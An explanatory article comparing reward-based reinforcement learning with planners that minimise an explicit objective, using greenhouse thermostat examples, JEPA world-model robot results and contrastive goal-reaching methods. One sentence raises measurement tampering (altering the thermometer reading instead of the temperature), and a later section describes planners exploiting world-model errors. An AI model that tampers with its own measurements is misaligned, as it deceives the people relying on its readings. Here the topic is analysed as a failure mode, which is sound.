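# Steering AI systems by an explicit objective instead of reward and punishment

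## What is a reward signal, and what would it mean to steer a system without one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers have used it to reach superhuman play at video games, master chess and Go, train robots, and teach mathematical reasoning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, 2025). Control engineers have long steered machines without such a score. They define a quantity, such as the temperature of a room, and build a machine that acts to bring it to a chosen value. Could AI systems work the same way, given a defined quantity and enough information about how their actions affect it? The question is partly about safety, because how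 a system gets its goal may affect what it pursues in situations it wasn't trained for.

A reward signal is a number that a system receives after an action and that makes similar actions more or less likely later. The reward function is the rule that computes this number from what happened. People often call a negative reward a punishment, which suggests pain, but the mechanism doesn't require feelings. For example, a very simple program might store one number for each available action and always pick the action with the highest number. If a reward of −2 lowers the number for the action just taken below that of another action, the program picks a different action next time. Whether some computer systems have feelings is a separate question, and the answer doesn't change this calculation.

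### A greenhouse at 20 degrees

In this example, a greenhouse is at 20 °C and its owner wants it at 21 °C. A controller can run the heater, which warms the greenhouse by 2 degrees, or leave it off, which lets the greenhouse cool by 1 degree. For simplicity, every trial starts at 20 °C.

One way to build the controller is as a planner, a procedure that predicts the outcomes of several courses of action and picks one by an explicit objective. The objective is a defined quantity or condition that the system uses to compare outcomes before acting. Here it is the distance from 21 degrees. Heating leads to 22, an error of 1, and leaving the heater off leads to 19, an error of 2, so the planner heats. It can choose correctly on its first attempt only because it already has the decision information, which consists of the present temperature, its two options and the effect of each. The part that predicts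 these effects is its world model, here the figures +2 and −1.

A reward learner can start without those figures and without the target. It stores a value for each action, both 0 at first, and its policy (the rule by which a system chooses actions from what it has observed) is to take the action with the higher value. After each trial it receives a reward equal to minus the error and updates the value of the action it took:

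new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward − old value)

The 0.5 is the learning rate, which sets how far one reward moves the value. Suppose the learner breaks the initial tie by leaving the heater off. After two trials, the owner changes the target to 18.

| Trial | Target | Action | Result | Reward | Value of heating | Value of not heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 °C | heater off | 19 °C | −2 | 0 | −1 |
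| 2 | 21 °C | heat | 22 °C | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 18 °C | heat | 22 °C | −4 | −2.25 | −1 |
| 4 | 18 °C | heater off | 19 °C | −1 | −2.25 | −1 |

By the end of the second trial the learner prefers heating, but only in the sense that its estimate for heating, −0.5, is higher than its estimate for the alternative, −1. When the target drops to 18, the planner switches at once because it now predicts an error of 4 from heating and 1 from the alternative. The learner has to overheat the greenhouse before its estimates change. If its learning rate were 0.1 from the time the target dropped, it would have to overheat the greenhouse twice before switching.

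Psychologists use a similar manipulation on animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes devaluation experiments, in which an outcome that used to be rewarding stops being so. An experimenter might move the water in a maze to a new place. If the rat stops heading for the old place after minimal training, researchers take this as evidence that it represents a goal rather than merely acting from habit. By this test, the greenhouse planner is goal-directed and the learner acts from habit. The test covers only how a system behaves now, not whether rewards shaped it earlier.

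The planner has the advantage when the target changes, but it can do worse than the learner when the heater changes. Suppose the target is back at 21 and a stronger heater adds 4 degrees. Heating now ends at 24, an error of 3, so the right choice is to leave the heater off and accept an error of 2. A planner that still has +2 in its world model will keep heating in every trial until someone or something corrects that figure. The learner has no world model to correct. Starting from the values it had after trial 2, it heats once, receives −3, lowers the value of heating to −1.75 and switches to leaving the heater off.

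A thermostat uses neither learning nor a model. It heats when the reading is below the target and otherwise stays off. At 20 degrees it heats for a target of 21 and stays off for a target of 18, as the planner does. But because it doesn't predict the effect of heating, it sometimes does worse than the planner. At 20.8 degrees with a target of 21, the thermostat heats and overshoots to 22.8, whereas the planner predicts an error of 1.8 with heating and 1.2 without, and leaves the heater off.

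Theorists studied machines of this sort before reinforcement learning was a field. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) analysed purpose in terms of feedback. This interest grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to work out from tracking data where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to shrink the gap between the current state and a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote, "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", by which they meant signals from the goal that hold back outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. A thermostat's error reading is feedback in this sense. It switches the heater but doesn't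 change the switching rule, so it is not a reward signal, even though engineers use the word "feedback" for both.

All three controllers get their only information about the air from a thermometer, so measurement tampering (changing the reading instead of the temperature) is possible.

### Three jobs for the same number

Steering by reward differs from steering by an explicit objective in how the system uses the number, not in whether the number comes from outside or inside the system. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, describes the common set-up in which the environment sends the reward, but he also draws an agent that computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with an internal goal.

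A number can update parameters, the adjustable values inside a program that determine its behaviour. This is what −2 did to the learner in the first trial. Murphy writes the general case as

θₜ = A(θₜ₋₁, aₜ, zₜ, rₜ)

where θ stands for the parameters of the policy, a for the action, z for the agent's internal state, r for the reward and A for the learning algorithm. Take r out of the formula and the policy no longer learns from how well it did.

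A system can also treat a number as an observation, like any other fact. A controller might have the correct world model but not know the target. It leaves the heater off, ends at 19 degrees and receives a score of −2. If it understands that the score is minus the error, it can infer that the target is 17 or 21. It then turns the heater on, ends at 22 and receives −1, which rules out 17. The controller has used the same two numbers the learner received to work out what the owner wants. The first score gave it no particular reason to avoid leaving the heater off, since that would have been the better choice if the target were 17. As a reward, however, −2 pushed the learner away from the action it had just taken, because the score was below that action's stored value of 0. Murphy describes a probabilistic version, in which an agent keeps a distribution over what it doesn't know and revises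 it by Bayes' rule as actions, observations and rewards come in. In such systems, the line between remembering a number and learning from it blurs, since a revised belief can last as long as a revised parameter.

The remaining job is to rank predicted outcomes before any action takes place. The planner used its errors of 1 and 2 to do this. It computed them before any heater had run, and one of the two predicted outcomes never happened.

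A utility function also ranks outcomes, or whole histories, by scoring how desirable they are. In decision theory, the scores matter only for the preferences they express. Abel and Ho recall von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, a utility function captures them and is unique only up to an affine transformation. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the preferences, so a single score, such as a utility of 7, has no meaning by itself.

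Scores that work as an objective can fail as a reward signal when a constant is added to them. Suppose we add 3 to every reward in the greenhouse, so that the reward is 3 minus the error. The ranking of outcomes stays the same, so a planner using these scores would still heat. But when a reward learner leaves the heater off in its first trial, it now receives +1, which raises the value of that action to 0.5, while the value of heating is still 0. The learner therefore keeps leaving the heater off, and it never learns that heating is better unless it sometimes tries an action at random.

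All this assumes that one can cleanly separate the part of a system that predicts from the part that evaluates. Amir and colleagues, who use "world model" more broadly to cover both, call these its descriptive and prescriptive aspects and doubt that minds keep them separate. In their account, the goal shapes what the agent represents. Someone crossing a busy road attends to the crossing and the pedestrian signal, but someone hailing a taxi there attends to which cars are taxis and whether they are free. The greenhouse example gives this view some support. The owner could replace 21 with 18 because the world model already represented temperature. For a target of 60% humidity, someone would first have to extend the model, because the planner would have nothing to compare with the target.

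### Feedback that evaluates and feedback that instructs

The stronger heater left the planner with a false figure in its world model. Correcting that figure is different from giving a reward, and a distinction from reinforcement learning textbooks helps explain why. Evaluative feedback indicates how good the chosen action was, but not whether it was the best or worst available. Instructive feedback indicates the correct action, whichever action the system took. The −2 after the first trial was evaluative. It didn't indicate whether heating would have gone better, so the learner had to try heating to find out. A gardener's note reading "at 20 degrees, heat" would have been instructive, and the learner would not have needed the experiment.

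The distinction also applies to feedback from people. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, classifies corrective feedback, which specifies what the agent did wrong and how to fix it, as instructive.

The planner's figure for the heater was false, so it predicted 22 degrees when the thermometer read 24. A training loss measures error, and training reduces it by adjusting a model's parameters. A common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the reading, which here is 4. The feedback is instructive because the reading is what the planner should have predicted. Training moves the planner's figure for the heater up from 2 towards 4. Once the figure passes 3, the planner predicts a larger error from heating than from not heating, so it leaves the heater off.

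Its behaviour has changed because of a corrective signal, yet nothing has rewarded or punished the act of heating. The loss attaches to the prediction. Suppose the model had predicted 22 and the greenhouse had landed on exactly 21, as the owner wished: the loss would be 1, despite a perfect result. If the model had predicted 60 and the greenhouse had duly reached 60, the loss would be zero and the tomatoes would be dead. A signal that can be at its best when the outcome is at its worst is a poor candidate for a reward on actions. (An engineer can turn it into one, for instance by paying a system to seek out situations that it predicts badly, but that takes an extra step.)

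The loss can be described as scoring an action. Murphy shows how to recast gradient descent, the standard procedure for reducing a loss, as a decision process. Each "action" is a choice of parameter values at which to evaluate the loss, and the resulting value takes the place of a reward. This is legitimate mathematics, but what acts in it is the training procedure, not the heater. The procedure also receives a gradient, which, unlike a reward alone, indicates the direction in which to move the parameters.

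### Three questions in one

"Can a system be steered without reward?" runs together questions that can have different answers.

Reward is one way to make a system capable, but not the only one. The greenhouse planner needed no reward, but only because a person typed in its world model, the +2 and −1. Murphy notes that the world model is typically unknown in problems of practical interest, so a system usually has to learn from errors in its predictions, from recorded examples or from trial and reward.

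A system that has already been built may not need reward to direct it. Changing 21 to 18 redirected the planner without any reward, and a system trained with thousands of rewards might be redirected the same way. Engineers can train a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a description of the desired outcome as an input. If they have rewarded it across enough different targets, it may switch to a new one without first making the learner's mistake. They would then have used reward to train the policy but not to give it the new target.

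The planner minimised the error and the learner's reward was minus the error, so formally they had the same goal. The reward hypothesis is the claim that maximising expected cumulative reward can express everything people mean by goals. If it is true, every explicit objective is a reward function of some kind. Abel and Ho treat reward as one of several languages for goals. Their list also includes logical conditions that a state of affairs either meets or fails, and thresholds at which an outcome counts as good enough.

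## How does a planner act on an objective that it is simply given?

The greenhouse planner had two possible actions and looked one step ahead. Most tasks take several actions in the right order. Classical planning, a long-established branch of AI, finds such sequences by search. Its goals are logical conditions, one of the kinds of goal Abel and Ho list.

A classical planner works from the current facts, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the system can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Suppose a robot is at a greenhouse bench with an empty watering can, and its goal is "the seedlings are wet".

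| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the tap | robot at bench | robot at tap |
| Fill the can | robot at tap, can empty | can full |
| Walk to the bench | robot at tap | robot at bench |
| Water the seedlings | robot at bench, can full | seedlings wet, can empty |

The planner tries the actions that the current facts allow. At first the robot can only walk to the tap. There it can fill the can or walk back, but walking back leads to a state the search has already visited, so the search drops that branch. With a full can the robot walks to the bench and waters the seedlings, and the goal condition holds. The plan has four actions, and none of them received a score. If the owner changes the goal to "the can is full", the same search over the same table stops after two actions.

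The number of states grows very fast with the number of facts. Thirty facts that can each be true or false allow more than a billion combinations, so practical planners estimate how far each state is from the goal and try the promising branches first. Someone also has to write the table correctly. If the can leaks and the table doesn't account for it, the robot will carry out all four actions and stop without having watered the seedlings.

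### Predict, score, act and look again

Model-predictive control, a method from control engineering, deals with the leak by planning again after every action. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Propose many action sequences of a fixed length, the planning horizon.
3. Predict with the world model where each sequence leads.
4. Score each predicted outcome by the objective.
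5. Execute the first action of the best sequence, discard the rest and return to step 1.

As a formula, the planner chooses actions a₁, …, a_H to minimise

d( F(s; a₁, …, a_H), g )

where s is the current state, F is the world model run forward for H steps, g is the goal and d is a distance. For the greenhouse planner, H was 1 and d was the difference in degrees.

A robot that works this way would notice the empty can at the bench and go back to the tap. It would keep going back until somebody fixed the can because, as with the stronger heater, replanning doesn't correct the false prediction in its world model.

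In the second step, the planner can't always try every option. A robot arm, for example, can move in infinitely many ways. A common solution is the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of random proposals, keeps the best few, centres the next batch on them and repeats. Suppose the greenhouse heater has a dial from 0 to 1 and the predicted change is 3 × setting − 1 degrees, so that 0 still cools the greenhouse by 1 degree and 1 still warms it by 2. The greenhouse is at 20 degrees and the target is 21. If the first batch contains the settings 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their predicted errors are 1.7, 1.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 degrees. The best two settings, 0.5 and 0.8, average 0.65, so the next batch clusters around 0.65, more tightly than the first and close to the ideal setting of two thirds. For a sequence of movements, the method does the same with every component of every movement at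 once.

Inside this search, a good score makes similar proposals more likely, so the scores resemble a reward signal. They differ in that they rate the predicted outcomes of actions the system hasn't taken. If the search starts afresh in the next cycle, they also don't affect later behaviour.

### A robot arm and a photograph

V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot controller from Meta, is given its goal as a photograph. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built its world model in two stages, described in *V-JEPA 2*. They first hid patches of each clip in more than a million hours of internet video and trained a network to predict features of the hidden patches rather than their pixels. An encoder, the part that turns images into numbers, computed the actual features, and the training loss measured how far the predictions were from them. The model therefore doesn't have to predict details such as the exact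 position of each blade of grass in a field.

Video alone doesn't record which action caused what. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a second network, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm under human remote control. This network takes the features of the current frame, the arm's position and a movement, and predicts the features of the next frame, a quarter of a second later. The researchers used no labels for task, success or reward. The recordings include failed attempts, which are as useful as successful ones because they show the effects of the arm's movements equally well.

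To set the arm a task, a person supplies a picture of the finished state. The encoder turns it into a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, about 360,000 in all. The planner then uses the cross-entropy method to find movements that minimise

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal ‖₁

P gives the features the model predicts after T movements, starting from arm position s and image features z. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two grids.

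When Assran and colleagues plotted this distance for one reaching task, it was lowest for a movement in the right direction but only about half as long as the true one. The arm replans after each movement, so an error like this mostly just slows it down. In three reaching tests, the gripper came within 4 cm of its goal, and the gap shrank at every step.

Assran and colleagues then compared the planner with two alternatives, in two laboratories that don't appear in the training recordings. The first, Octo, is a goal-conditioned policy. It also takes a goal image, but it imitates recorded movements instead of planning. Its developers had trained it on over a million robot trajectories, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on the full dataset from which their own 62 hours came. The second, Cosmos, is a world model that generates video. They tested it with the same kind of planner in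 one laboratory. They ran ten trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding the cup | 15% | 75% | not tested | 60% |
| Move while holding the box | 70% | 75% | not tested | 70% |
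| Pick up and place the cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place the box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

The planner clearly works, but these percentages are rough. V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed the box in 65% of trials but grasped it in only 25% of trials that tested grasping alone, even though picking up a box requires grasping it. The comparison with Cosmos also reflects differences in the amount of search as well as model quality. Cosmos took four minutes to choose a movement using batches of 80 proposals, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds using batches of 800.

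The arm had extra help with the picking and placing tasks. It received three photographs to work towards in turn: the gripper holding the object (4 steps), the object near its destination (10 steps) and the final state (4 steps). No reward steered the arm, but a person had already put the stages of the task in order. In the comparison with Cosmos, both planners looked only one movement ahead. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the picture which way "forward" is.

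### Learning the features without a reward

Other systems apply the same method in simulation and get their features in different ways. *DINO-WM* (2024) uses an existing image encoder, DINOv2, and trains only the part that predicts the effects of actions. It can plan from the same starting image towards different goal images without further training.

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) introduces PLDM, which learns its encoder and predictor together. The aim is to use a dataset of states and actions, without rewards, to produce a policy that can perform many tasks in the same environment. The paper still defines each task by a reward function that the policy should maximise.

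Training both parts together can lead to what engineers call collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same features. Prediction then becomes trivial, and the training loss falls to zero. But every outcome is also at distance zero from every goal, so the objective can no longer separate good plans from bad ones. PLDM guards against collapse with several extra loss terms. One forces the features to vary. Another trains a small network to recover the action from the features before and after it, which would be impossible if every image had the same features.

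*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects success rates on four simulated tasks. LeWorldModel is another system that learns its encoder and predictor together. The last row is the paper's own model, which also learns to match its features to measured positions and speeds.

| System | Moving between two rooms | Reaching with a jointed arm | Pushing a T-shaped block | Moving a cube |
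|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
| PLDM | 97% | 78% | 78% | 65% |
| LeWorldModel | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues | 100% | 85% | 98% | 87% |

Liu and colleagues took the first three rows from the LeWorldModel paper and tested their own model on 50 fixed problems per task. The numbers are high partly because each goal is only 25 simulation steps from the start.

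### Longer tasks without intermediate photographs

Planning further ahead is harder for two reasons. A world model that predicts many steps builds each prediction on its previous ones, so errors accumulate. The number of possible movement sequences also grows exponentially with the number of steps. If an arm had ten options per movement, an 18-step task would allow 10¹⁸ sequences.

One response is to use a much larger model and train it to make long predictions. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) scaled the V-JEPA 2-AC design up to 8 billion parameters and trained it on 23 datasets from 12 robot platforms, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. Their planner receives a single photograph of the final state. On a real robot arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and picked and placed them in 27%. A model half its size did so in 60%,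 30% and 21%. These results aren't directly comparable with V-JEPA 2-AC's 80% and 65% for picking and placing, because V-JEPA 2-AC had intermediate photographs and the set-ups differ in other ways.

Zholus and colleagues also ran π₀.₅, a model that follows written instructions and was trained to imitate demonstrations. It succeeded at picking and placing in 53% of trials but never at lifting. They suspect that verbs such as "lift" were too rare in its training data, a problem that a goal image avoids. They treat these figures as context rather than a fair comparison because the two systems differ in both training and instructions.

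In simulation, Zholus and colleagues measured how much training each ability took. Simple reaching appeared after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, getting around an obstacle began to improve rapidly at about 10²¹, and pushing an object towards a target appeared only at about 10²². But small models often beat large ones on the obstacle task when they had practised predicting only two steps ahead from their own outputs. With sharper images and ten-step practice at the end of training, success rose predictably with computation.

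Another response is to let the system find its own intermediate goals. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several world models, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below and uses its own features. The top level plans a few long steps towards the final goal. Its first predicted state becomes the goal for the level below, and so on down to the bottom level, which outputs movements. These predicted states replace the extra photographs that people had to take for V-JEPA 2-AC.

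The main test was a simulated maze in which a four-legged "ant" had to walk to a given place. A planner with one level succeeded in 18% of trials, compared with 39% for two levels, 73% for three and 63% for four. The three-level planner also used less computation than the single-level one. It did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to supply enough training examples with long strides. Zhang and colleagues also trained the system on recordings of real robots, but they only checked how closely the planned paths followed those of human operators, and no physical robot has yet carried out the system's plans.

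### Distances that mislead the search

Distance in features can be a poor measure of progress on the task. In the ant maze, Zhang and colleagues found that the distance at the bottom level hardly changed until the ant was close to its goal, so it gave the search almost no guidance. The features at that level include the pose of every leg, which matters little when the goal is only to get the ant to the far corner. Higher levels, which predict over longer periods, drop the fast leg movements but keep the ant's position, so the distance falls smoothly as the ant moves along the corridors towards the goal.

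They separated the effect of this better distance from the effect of splitting the task. When they kept the single-level planner but measured the distance to the goal in the top-level features of a three-level model, it succeeded 22% of the time. A rival hierarchy that splits the task in time but uses the same features at every level succeeded a little over half as often as H-JEPA, which reached 73%. This suggests that the planner needed both the better distance and the split task to do that well in this maze.

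Minimizing straight-line distance to the goal can also lead a planner into a dead end. In RoboJEPA's obstacle test, the goal is behind a kitchen appliance, so the arm has to move away from the direct line to reach it. With small models, the arm got stuck on the wrong side of the appliance.

The distance can fail completely if the encoder leaves out what the task depends on. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, took a LeWorldModel design that solves 98% of the T-block problems and trained it on scenes with several small objects. It solved 3 of 1,200. A hand-written controller with access to the simulator's internal state solved every scene in the three easier of the four difficulty levels, so the tasks were feasible. But the actions changed only 0.37% of the image per step, against 0.64% with the T-block, so the encoder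 could ignore the moving bodies with almost no increase in training loss, and it did. The positions of the pusher and the objects could not be recovered from its features, so every plan scored about the same.

Strohm and colleagues added a loss term for recovering the action from consecutive features, as in PLDM, and success rose from 0.3% to 35%. Most of the gain came from scenes where the pusher only had to move to a zone. Success was 16% on the hard pushing scenes and stayed at zero on the hardest. They also replaced the goal image with a sentence that a small extra network translates into goal features. The planner reached the named zone in 84% of trials with a sentence, compared with 100% with an image, but it rarely completed a push when given a single sentence.

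In these failures, the goal image showed exactly what the researchers wanted. The mismatch arose when the encoder turned the image into numbers, because the explicit objective that the planner minimises is a distance between learned features that nobody specified by hand.

### Plans that exploit the world model's errors

A false prediction can mislead the search, just as a misleading distance can. The planner picks the sequence with the best predicted outcome, so it favours sequences whose outcomes the model overrates. Suppose the greenhouse has a roof vent that was never open in the training data, and the model wrongly predicts that opening it will bring the air to the target of exactly 21 degrees. The model correctly predicts that the heater will bring the air to 22 degrees. The planner therefore opens the vent in January, because the false prediction is closer to the target than the correct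 one.

A more thorough search is more likely to find a plan that the world model wrongly predicts will be perfect. If the model makes this error on one in a thousand action sequences, a batch of 80 random proposals has about an 8% chance of containing at least one of them, and a batch of 800 has about a 55% chance. Better search leads to better plans only as long as the world model is accurate for all the sequences the search considers.

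Engineers can keep the search close to what the training data covers. Assran and colleagues limited each proposed movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were unusual in that data. Planning again after each action also helps, if the first action did no lasting harm. A mistaken plan of this kind differs from measurement tampering because the real outcome is bad by the planner's own objective, and the next camera image or thermometer reading will show it.

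The planner could also account for how reliable a prediction is. Huang (2026) points out in *VJEPA* that world models of this family output one predicted future with no estimate of its uncertainty, so a guess about an unfamiliar action looks the same as a prediction supported by thousands of examples. He proposes a model that instead predicts a range of possible futures with probabilities. So far he has tested it on a small artificial system with distracting noise, not on a robot.

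### LeCun's proposal

Yann LeCun, a co-author of the papers on V-JEPA 2, DINO-WM, PLDM and H-JEPA, set out the plan behind them in *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022). People often call the approach objective-driven AI. In Huang's summary, agents should learn to predict the world at several levels of detail and over several timescales, then use these predictions for model-predictive control. They shouldn't need to reconstruct every pixel or model rewards explicitly. Huang describes the 2022 paper as a blueprint that didn't specify how to train such a system.

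Later systems provide much of what was missing. V-JEPA 2-AC learned mainly from watching video, plus a small amount of robot data, and it plans on real hardware without reward. H-JEPA adds multiple levels and timescales. No single system yet combines the two, because H-JEPA learned its hierarchy from recordings that include actions, and its advantage in closed-loop control has been demonstrated only in simulation.

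The objectives also cover much less than the ones LeCun proposed. His design has a cost module with built-in costs that learning can't change and a trained part that estimates future costs. V-JEPA 2-AC minimises a single distance to one goal image at a time. Knocking over a glass next to the cup raises that distance only because the glass stands upright in the goal image. Knocking over a glass outside the camera's view doesn't affect it.

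### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

These planners have a world model because engineers put one in. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need one, since a machine can keep observing the world directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, whatever its design or training.

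Their agent is a goal-conditioned policy. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the tap, then the bench", or a choice between such sequences. The number n is the length of the longest sequence that the agent can handle. The number δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent: if the best agent reaches a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, this agent reaches it with probability at least 0.72. Let P be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ the estimate that one can extract from the agent's choices. Then

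|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.11 when n = 51 and about 0.05 when n = 201. Agents that manage longer sequences must therefore have a more accurate model.

The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a machine jams with an unknown probability. The agent can press a left button and succeed if the machine then jams at most k times in 100 runs, or press a right button and succeed if it jams more than k times. A competent agent presses the right button when k is small and the left button when k is large. If it switches when k is about 30, we can infer a jamming probability of about 0.3 from its choices, without looking inside the agent.

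The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent can observe the state fully and get from any state to any other. The failure limit also has to hold for every goal up to length n, although the proof uses only a small subset of them. To test how much this last condition matters, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the condition, but the extracted models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

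The result doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at bringing about the right next state while its choices carry no information about the probabilities. The theorem also doesn't apply to the greenhouse reward learner, which has only one goal and one step. For rare events, the theorem's bound is loose. With P = 0.001, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.007, nearly seven times the probability. An agent can therefore be good at most long tasks and still have a badly wrong estimate of how likely a rare accident is.

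Even without an explicit planner, an agent that is trained on rewards and meets the theorem's conditions must have absorbed the same facts about actions and outcomes that V-JEPA 2-AC learned from recordings. These facts are present in its policy in the sense that someone could work them out from its choices. The theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses them to plan, and the policy may produce those choices without ever comparing predicted outcomes.

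## Can a system learn to reach goals without being rewarded in training?

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers goal-conditioned policies however engineers trained them. The obvious way to train one is to give it a goal, let it act and reward it for reaching the goal. This works badly when the system is unlikely to reach the goal by luck, because every attempt then gets the same reward. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, the goal is a particular pattern, and the reward is −1 for every step on which the pattern is wrong. Forty bits allow about a trillion patterns, so a learner that starts by flipping bits at random will in practice never get any reward except −1.

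A system can learn from a failed attempt through hindsight relabelling, which treats the state the attempt reached as if it had been the goal. This is legitimate because the goal influences which actions the system picks, but not what those actions do.

In the earlier example of the greenhouse heater with a dial, the temperature starts at 20 degrees and the target is 21. A system without a world model tries a setting of 0.5 and ends at 20.5, then tries 0.9 and ends at 21.7. Both attempts miss the target, but relabelling each one with the temperature it reached turns it into a correct example, since 0.5 was the right setting for a target of 20.5 and 0.9 was the right setting for 21.7. A straight line through these two examples gives a setting of two thirds for 21 degrees, which is exactly right.

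Andrychowicz and colleagues still use rewards. Their program stores each step twice, once with the original goal and once with a substitute, recomputes the reward for the substitute, and passes both records to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. *GCHR* (2025), a later paper on the technique, points out that the relabelled steps carry positive rewards by construction. Relabelling therefore gives the algorithm some successes to learn from. In the switch experiment, the algorithm could handle at most 13 switches without relabelling and 50 with it. The method also taught a simulated robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects using a reward that depended only on whether the task was complete. It worked better with this reward than with one that people had shaped to guide the arm.

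One can train a policy without any reward by treating a state it later reached as the goal and training it to repeat the action it took. The straight line through the two dial settings was an example of this. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods on simulated robots. They were somewhat useful for moving objects with an arm, but never succeeded in certain other environments. One weakness of plain imitation is that it copies detours, so a system that once wandered for 200 steps before arriving somewhere nearby learns to repeat the wandering.

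### Learning which actions lead where

Contrastive reinforcement learning compares actions by how likely they are to lead to the goal. A critic learns which states tend to follow which actions, and the policy, called the actor, learns to pick actions that the critic associates with the goal.

The critic contains two networks. One turns a state s and an action a into a list of numbers φ(s, a), and the other turns a possible later state into a list ψ of the same length. To score a pair, the critic multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, an operation written φ · ψ. In training, it gets a recorded step, a state s₁ that came later in the same run, and other states s₂, …, s_N drawn from elsewhere in the records. Its training loss is

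L = −log [ exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(s₁)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(sⱼ)) ]

where the sum covers all N candidates. The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the true later state. If the critic scores it at 2 and three wrong candidates at 0, this probability is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. A critic that scored all four equally would have a loss of 1.39.

With enough training, the score for a goal g approaches

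φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g)

Here p(g | s, a) is the probability of being at g after taking action a in state s, with earlier times weighted more heavily, and p(g) is how common g is in the records overall. If the system ends up at the goal 10% of the time after turning left and 2% of the time overall, the score for turning left is log 5, or about 1.6. The term log p(g) is the same for every action, so the highest-scoring action is the one that makes the goal most likely. Unlike the planners, the system never predicts a next state or searches through sequences of actions.

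Like the greenhouse planner's prediction error, the critic's loss does not reward actions. Whether the actor is trained by reward is less clear. It adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely, as a reward would. But the critic's score is an estimate of what an action will lead to, and it can cover actions the system has never taken. The score resembles those used in the cross-entropy method, except that it has a lasting effect on the policy.

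### One goal, and nothing else

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, tried an extreme version of this method. They gave the system one observation of the finished task and had it attempt that task in every trial, without easier goals to practise on. They expected this to fail because the critic has no useful information about a goal the system has never reached. They tested it on three tasks with a simulated robot arm and one maze.

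| Task | Successes by a policy acting at random | Average trials before the first success with contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 0 in 600,000 trials | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 0 in 600,000 trials | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 0 in 600,000 trials | 15,895 |
| Get through a spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 trials | 11,724 |

All five training runs went on to solve the arm tasks. The arm learned to move its hand first, then to nudge the object, then to pick it up, although nobody had listed these stages. Its solution varied between runs. In one, the arm pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it across, while in another it lifted the block and gently dropped it.

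Liu and colleagues tested several competing methods on the same single goal. Three used soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm: one with a sparse reward (1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere), one with that reward plus hindsight relabelling, and one with a dense reward that changes continuously with progress. A fourth method generates its own intermediate goals. These methods rarely reached the goal, except for the fourth in the maze. The dense-reward system earned more reward as training went on, so it was learning, but it did not learn to complete the task. Contrastive learning with one hard goal even outperformed contrastive learning with a human-designed range of easy and hard goals.

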